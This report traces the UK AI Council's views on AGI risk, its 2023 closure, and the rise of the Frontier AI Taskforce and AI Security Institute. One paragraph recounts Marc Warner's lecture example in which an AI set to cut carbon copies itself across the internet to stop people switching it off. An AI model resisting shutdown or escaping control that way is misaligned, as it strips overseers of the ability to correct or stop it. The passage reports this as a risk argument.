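Warner thought existing kinds of rules could cover "narrow" AI, such as a program that looks for cancer in scans. He considered AGI different because its developers aimed to match or exceed people at essentially every task. He argued that humans dominate the planet largely because of their intelligence, and that nobody could give a good scientific reason why building something as clever or cleverer should be safe. He wanted transparency, audits and more built-in safety technology. At the very least,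 he wanted strong limits on the computing power developers could use, and he thought governments might one day decide to ban algorithms above a certain size or complexity.

The BBC put two objections to Warner. Some critics say that worrying about AGI distracts from existing problems, such as bias in recruitment tools and facial recognition. Warner compared this to choosing between safe cars and safe aeroplanes, and said he wanted both. That is fair in principle, but ministers have limited time, and one subject can crowd out another. Others fear that heavy regulation will drive away investors. Warner replied that safety could become a competitive advantage, since an aeroplane is no use unless its engines work. This argument is more persuasive for ordinary products, where failure hurts the buyer, than for a system that might endanger everyone.

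Warner (2023) gave a fuller account that November, after the Council had closed, in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Gresham College. He argued that a very capable system could be dangerous without being malicious. If someone told it to reduce the carbon in the atmosphere, people whose livelihoods depended on emissions might try to switch it off. It might then copy itself across the internet to prevent them, because surviving would help it reach its goal. He said that researchers had ideas for a reliable off switch, such as making a system permanently uncertain about what people want, but that systems would not have one by default.

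Warner was less certain about policy in the lecture than in the interview. He grouped opinions by how soon people thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might arrive, and how hard they thought it would be to make it care about human values. People who expected it soon and thought the problem hard tended to favour strict controls, while those who disagreed on both points wanted open research and wide use. He said nobody knew who was right, and warned that bad regulation could make matters worse.

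Warner's commercial interests conflict. Faculty told the BBC that it was OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers use ChatGPT and its other products safely, so a limit on computing power that hurt OpenAI could perhaps hurt Faculty too. But demand for audits and safety work would benefit a company that sold them, so Warner's views could help Faculty even if they are sincere. In the lecture, he presented Faculty's own products as one of several safer approaches.

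In the interview, one Council member gave his own opinion. Digital Watch's *UK's AI Council considers a ban of powerful AI systems* wrongly attributes the idea of a ban to the whole committee in its headline and says in its summary that the Council was discussing one. Members sat as individuals, and neither the April nor the June minutes record any discussion of a ban.

Another member took almost the opposite view within days. On 6 June, Lawrence (2023) wrote to the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, warning against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He signed as a member of the Council and interim chair of the CDEI, among other roles, and did not mention Warner. He wanted ministers to focus on practical measures already in progress, including the Online Safety Bill and the standard for algorithmic transparency, and to give existing regulators the power to deal with new problems.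 He gave no reasons for thinking the existential threats unlikely, and the measures he listed were not designed for the systems that worried Warner. Still, given his letter, the Council very probably had no common position on a ban.

### Safety research at the last meeting

Both men attended the Council's final meeting on 21 June, which included an item on where the UK should focus its AI safety research. The minutes summarise the discussion in only two bullet points. Members wanted research that connected different disciplines and concentrated on outcomes, better public understanding, frameworks for weighing risks and opportunities, and broader intellectual property rights. They also said the UK should aim to influence AI technologies before companies released them, which fits the proving-ground proposal. In a separate item on regulation, they raised the government's use of AI and risks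 to democracy. The minutes do not mention AGI, alignment or limits on computing power. Because the Council was closing, members could not turn their suggestions into formal advice.

The Council may appear to have neglected long-term risk, even though its remit included horizon-scanning, it could call on Russell and Hassabis, and a DeepMind executive sat on it for most of its existence. In early 2023, as Verdict reported, Tony Blair and William Hague said the government's AI advisers had "failed to anticipate the trajectory of progress". That criticism is fairly strong on LLMs, because the Council described five years of rapid development in a memo it wrote only at the end of that period.

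The Council has a better defence on AGI, at least at first. The UK government had asked it to support the growth and adoption of AI, extinction was not a mainstream concern in AI policy in 2019 or 2020, and a committee of part-time volunteers had to leave some things out. This defence becomes much weaker after September 2021, when ministers put AGI into the national strategy and asked the Council to help hold them to account for the strategy's actions. These included assessing long-term safety and preventing catastrophic risks. A year later, officials updated members on the strategy and asked for their priorities, but the minutes record nothing about long-term safety or catastrophic risks. The minutes are brief, and members may have asked about them in private. If they did not, this was a clearer failure than any omission from the Roadmap, because these subjects were by then part of their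 job.

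## Why the Council was closed in 2023 and what replaced it

### From the white paper to the last meeting

The first public sign that the Council might close came in the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Ministers promised to "review the role of the AI Council" and consider how experts could best help put the new regulatory framework into practice. The same month they announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team of government and industry experts. On 24 April they announced the taskforce's first funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.

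Two days later the official in charge of the Taskforce briefed the Council. Members offered their support and welcomed "ongoing engagement", according to the minutes, so they probably expected the Council to have some part in what followed. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair. The Council held its last meeting three days later.

Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, thanked members at the meeting and told them their terms were ending. A director at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then explained that the department would ask experts from across technology for advice on particular issues as they arose, and would invite Council members to be among them. According to the AI Council's minutes, members wanted the new arrangement to provide "critical challenge", look out for new developments and include people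 with different backgrounds and views. They then moved on to ordinary business, including whether regulators could keep up with AI, and thought some regulators were moving faster than others.

The consultation on the white paper was still open that day, so the government had settled the Council's future before it finished consulting on the framework that the review was supposed to help with. It announced the decision on 7 July, 16 days after the Council's last meeting.

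### The reasons the government gave

The UK government said in its closure notice that members' terms were ending and that DSIT was setting up a wider group of advisers to cover other subjects as well as AI. It also quoted the white paper's promise of a review, but gave no findings from one.

The end of members' terms only weakly explains the closure. Of the 19 people on the final list, 17 had belonged to the Council since 2019. Their first three-year terms should have run out in 2022, so ministers must have either renewed those terms or let the members stay on past the limit. Lila Ibrahim and Adrian Joseph, who joined around March 2021, seem to have had several months of their terms left. In any case, DSIT could have replaced members whose terms had ended without closing the Council.

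The wish for more flexible advice is more plausible. DSIT was a new department responsible for many technologies, and it gave much the same explanation when it ended another advisory board that September. The closure therefore looks more like a general preference for individual advisers over standing committees than a judgment on the Council's work. The drawback is that individual advisers mostly answer the questions a department asks them, while a committee that sets its own priorities can raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid.

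In October an MP asked why the government had disbanded the Council, whether any of its members had joined the Taskforce, and what each body's terms of reference were. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the technology minister Paul Scully (2023) repeated the two explanations and added that DSIT wanted more diverse advice. He did not say whether any members had joined the Taskforce, and the only term of reference he mentioned was the Council's three-year limit. He also said DSIT "will be establishing" the group of advisers, which it had announced more than three months earlier.

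### How the Taskforce's aim changed

In April 2023 the Taskforce's main aim was sovereign capability. The government wanted public services to benefit from foundation models, and planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for those services, which would create work for British companies. It expected the first pilots within six months. This was close to what the Council had asked for in its memo on LLMs, and Marc Warner, speaking as Faculty's chief executive, welcomed the money in the government's press release. Ministers also mentioned safety, largely as a way to win the trust businesses and the public would need before using AI.

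By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said that safety research would be a main focus in the coming months, in preparation for an international summit that the UK would host in November. On 7 September they renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. A ministerial statement to UK Parliament gave the reason as the team's role in evaluating the risks of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to do this.

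Wendy Hall described the same change to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said that the Taskforce had begun by considering whether Britain should develop its own LLMs, and had then "gone off on safety". She dated the change in government thinking to the spring, when ChatGPT was attracting attention and the prime minister was turning to OpenAI and other companies for help with the threats and opportunities. She thought the safety work was good but very narrow, and wanted the government to return to sovereign capability.

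Hogarth did not accept that he had given up on the opportunities. He had told the same committee in September that it was "a sequencing challenge" and that the risks to national security had to come first.

### The case for a technical team

Hogarth's main argument was that private companies now led AI research, and that a government without its own experts would have to let them mark "their own homework". When he arrived at DSIT, a department of about 1,500 civil servants, he found only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to work there. By 12 September the Taskforce had ten such people, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from that day, although Hogarth said companies were offering them ten times the pay. At the end of October, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that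 the research team's capacity had tripled.

On 8 November, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two more reasons for governments to test AI models. He said companies do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. They also lose money for every month that testing delays a product, so competition pressures them to test less. The committee heard that nine leading developers had just agreed to let governments test their next models before release.

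This is a strong case for employing researchers inside government, and a committee of part-time volunteers could not have done their work. But the committee had a very different job, so the argument gives little reason for closing it.

| | AI Council | Frontier AI Taskforce, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advice on AI policy as a whole, and leadership of the AI ecosystem | Research on the risks of the most advanced models |
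| Money | No fund for projects announced | An initial £100 million |
| Staff | Around twenty volunteers, with civil servants as secretariat | A growing research team, with civil servants alongside |
| Powers | Advice only | Authority to make decisions quickly, but access to models only by agreement with companies |
| Outside advice | Members from companies, universities, public bodies and charities | A board mainly from AI research and national security |

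The Taskforce's freedom also had limits. It was part of DSIT, subject to normal Treasury spending controls, and DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for it. But Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary.

The Taskforce's advisory board started with seven members, none of whom had sat on the Council. They included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job only 11 weeks. He also mentioned that Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor on the board, could speak about patients who had used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves before seeing a doctor.

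The Council's closest connection to the Taskforce was commercial. Warner's firm, Faculty, became a partner organisation of the Taskforce, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*.

The Taskforce replaced the Council as the main group of outside experts with ministers' attention, and Hall thought that government strategy had come to centre on its work. But a new group of advisers was meant to replace the Council itself. The government called the Taskforce "separate but complementary" to this group, which fairly describes their jobs. If the group was slow to form, or never did, then for a time nobody was doing the Council's work of giving broad, independent advice.

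### The end of the CDEI's board, and the critics

DSIT closed the CDEI's advisory board without a public announcement on 9 September, two days after it renamed the Taskforce. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* broke the story and reported that DSIT had changed the board's web page without triggering an alert to subscribers. The CDEI itself continued without its eight outside experts. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

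DSIT told journalists that board members had served fixed terms and that it was "now tapping into a broader group of expertise". A month later, Scully spoke of the advisers as a future plan. In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023), one former board member said the board could have continued. The former member thought it was easy for ministers to concentrate on future "existential" risks because this spared them the detail of how public bodies were already using AI.

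The critics may have blamed the Taskforce too much. A former senior CDEI official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested" in the centre's work by the time it had its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state. The official said the Office for AI had also struggled to get the government's attention, with its white papers "delayed and delayed and delayed". If this anonymous account is right, the older bodies were losing influence well before Hogarth arrived.

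Lawrence had mixed feelings about the Taskforce. He told the Lords he supported a central team with backing from the top of government, and had pressed for something similar in the Roadmap. But he was "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise, since he had been working with it for seven years. He also thought people were paying too much attention to a fairly small sum. UKRI spent around £7 billion a year, and its new £30 million programme on responsible AI, which the Council had helped prepare for, had received little notice.

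Lawrence's most useful criticism drew on research into how organisations absorb new ideas. A central group of specialists can learn quickly but finds it hard to spread what it knows. Experts who work within ordinary teams understand those teams' problems better. He had seen this at Amazon, where he said machine-learning projects failed unless the people responsible for the problem were closely involved. The Taskforce was a central group, so it would need to work hard to be useful to a government call centre, for example.

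Hall was more direct, saying, "There is no independent advisory board taking this issue to government at the moment." She wanted a new AI council with a broad remit, though not necessarily the same people, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire" on the national strategy. She received no regular updates and did not know whether she was still the government's AI Skills Champion. She also worried that the focus on the summit was causing the UK to fall behind in other areas, and noted that Singapore had overtaken it for third place in an international AI index. A few months of attention to safety can hardly explain much of that change, and Hall herself said that research funding and doctoral training were continuing. Her criticism about the missing advisers was better supported, because Scully confirmed nine days later that DSIT had yet to set up the group.

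### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

After the November summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute. According to techUK, its original priorities were evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The institute is still part of the government and now regularly compares models as part of its research. In one comparison, it found that two leading open models had cyber abilities similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

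The institute resembles the "proving ground" for testing models that Lawrence's subgroup of the Council had proposed in April 2023, but there is little sign that the idea for the institute came from the subgroup. Lawrence told the Lords that he had chaired a group to suggest projects for the Taskforce, and that the group had no proposal on defence, which was close to the Taskforce's initial focus.

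In July 2026 the government created another AI Taskforce, this time at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Patrick Vallance, a contributor to the Council's Roadmap, as chair. Saran (2026), in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, notes that it borrows from the pandemic taskforces, as the 2023 version did. Ollie Ilott, the senior civil servant who directed the Frontier AI Taskforce, also leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

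The institute's staff have the kind of access to the prime minister that Hogarth had. On 30 November 2026 its directors published an open letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The same day Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported him as saying that conversations with the institute and the heads of AI laboratories had led him to think that people might soon play little or no part in developing AI (张, 2026, *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*).

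The government returned to sovereign capability in a different form. In 2023 it set aside about £900 million for a supercomputer and shared computing for researchers, and Hogarth's team helped establish one of the resulting machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol. A programme called Sovereign AI later began supporting British start-ups. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* covers uses such as shorter NHS waiting lists and better cyber security. The competition is closer to the Council's suggestion that the government become an early customer of British firms than to a national LLM.

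### Who advises the government now

The UK government said on the Council's web page that members "will be invited" to become individual advisers, but DSIT appears never to have published a list of the wider group. Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, listed the department's ministerial appointments in December 2025, and the group was not among them. DSIT may still have consulted some former members informally, which would not necessarily require an appointment.

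The Office for AI outlasted the Council. Hall heard in October 2023 that the Office was much bigger than before but was spending most of its time on the summit. By the end of 2025 DSIT had an AI Opportunities Directorate, whose director appears in the minutes of the AI Energy Council (2025). The directorate probably took over some of the Office's work.

Outside advice now comes from several individuals and specialist groups:

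- Three "AI Ambassadors" began one-year terms in November 2025, at two days a year each. The prime minister has also had a personal adviser on AI, but Jade Leung gave up that post in September 2026, and the government had yet to name a successor when it announced her departure in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
- The Responsible AI Advisory Panel has an independent chair and 14 outside members, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. It advises on the government's own use of AI.
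- A group of experts from industry, universities and civil society advises on a planned national data library, as described in DSIT's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group*.
- The AI Energy Council brings ministers together with energy and technology companies to discuss electricity for data centres.
- Technical working groups cover AI and copyright. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in October 2025 that the government was setting them up.

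The Responsible AI Advisory Panel is the body most like the AI Council. Ministers attend its meetings, and its job includes challenging the government as well as advising it. But it would have no obvious reason to discuss AI in schools, the supply of researchers or the regulation of private companies, all of which the Council could discuss.
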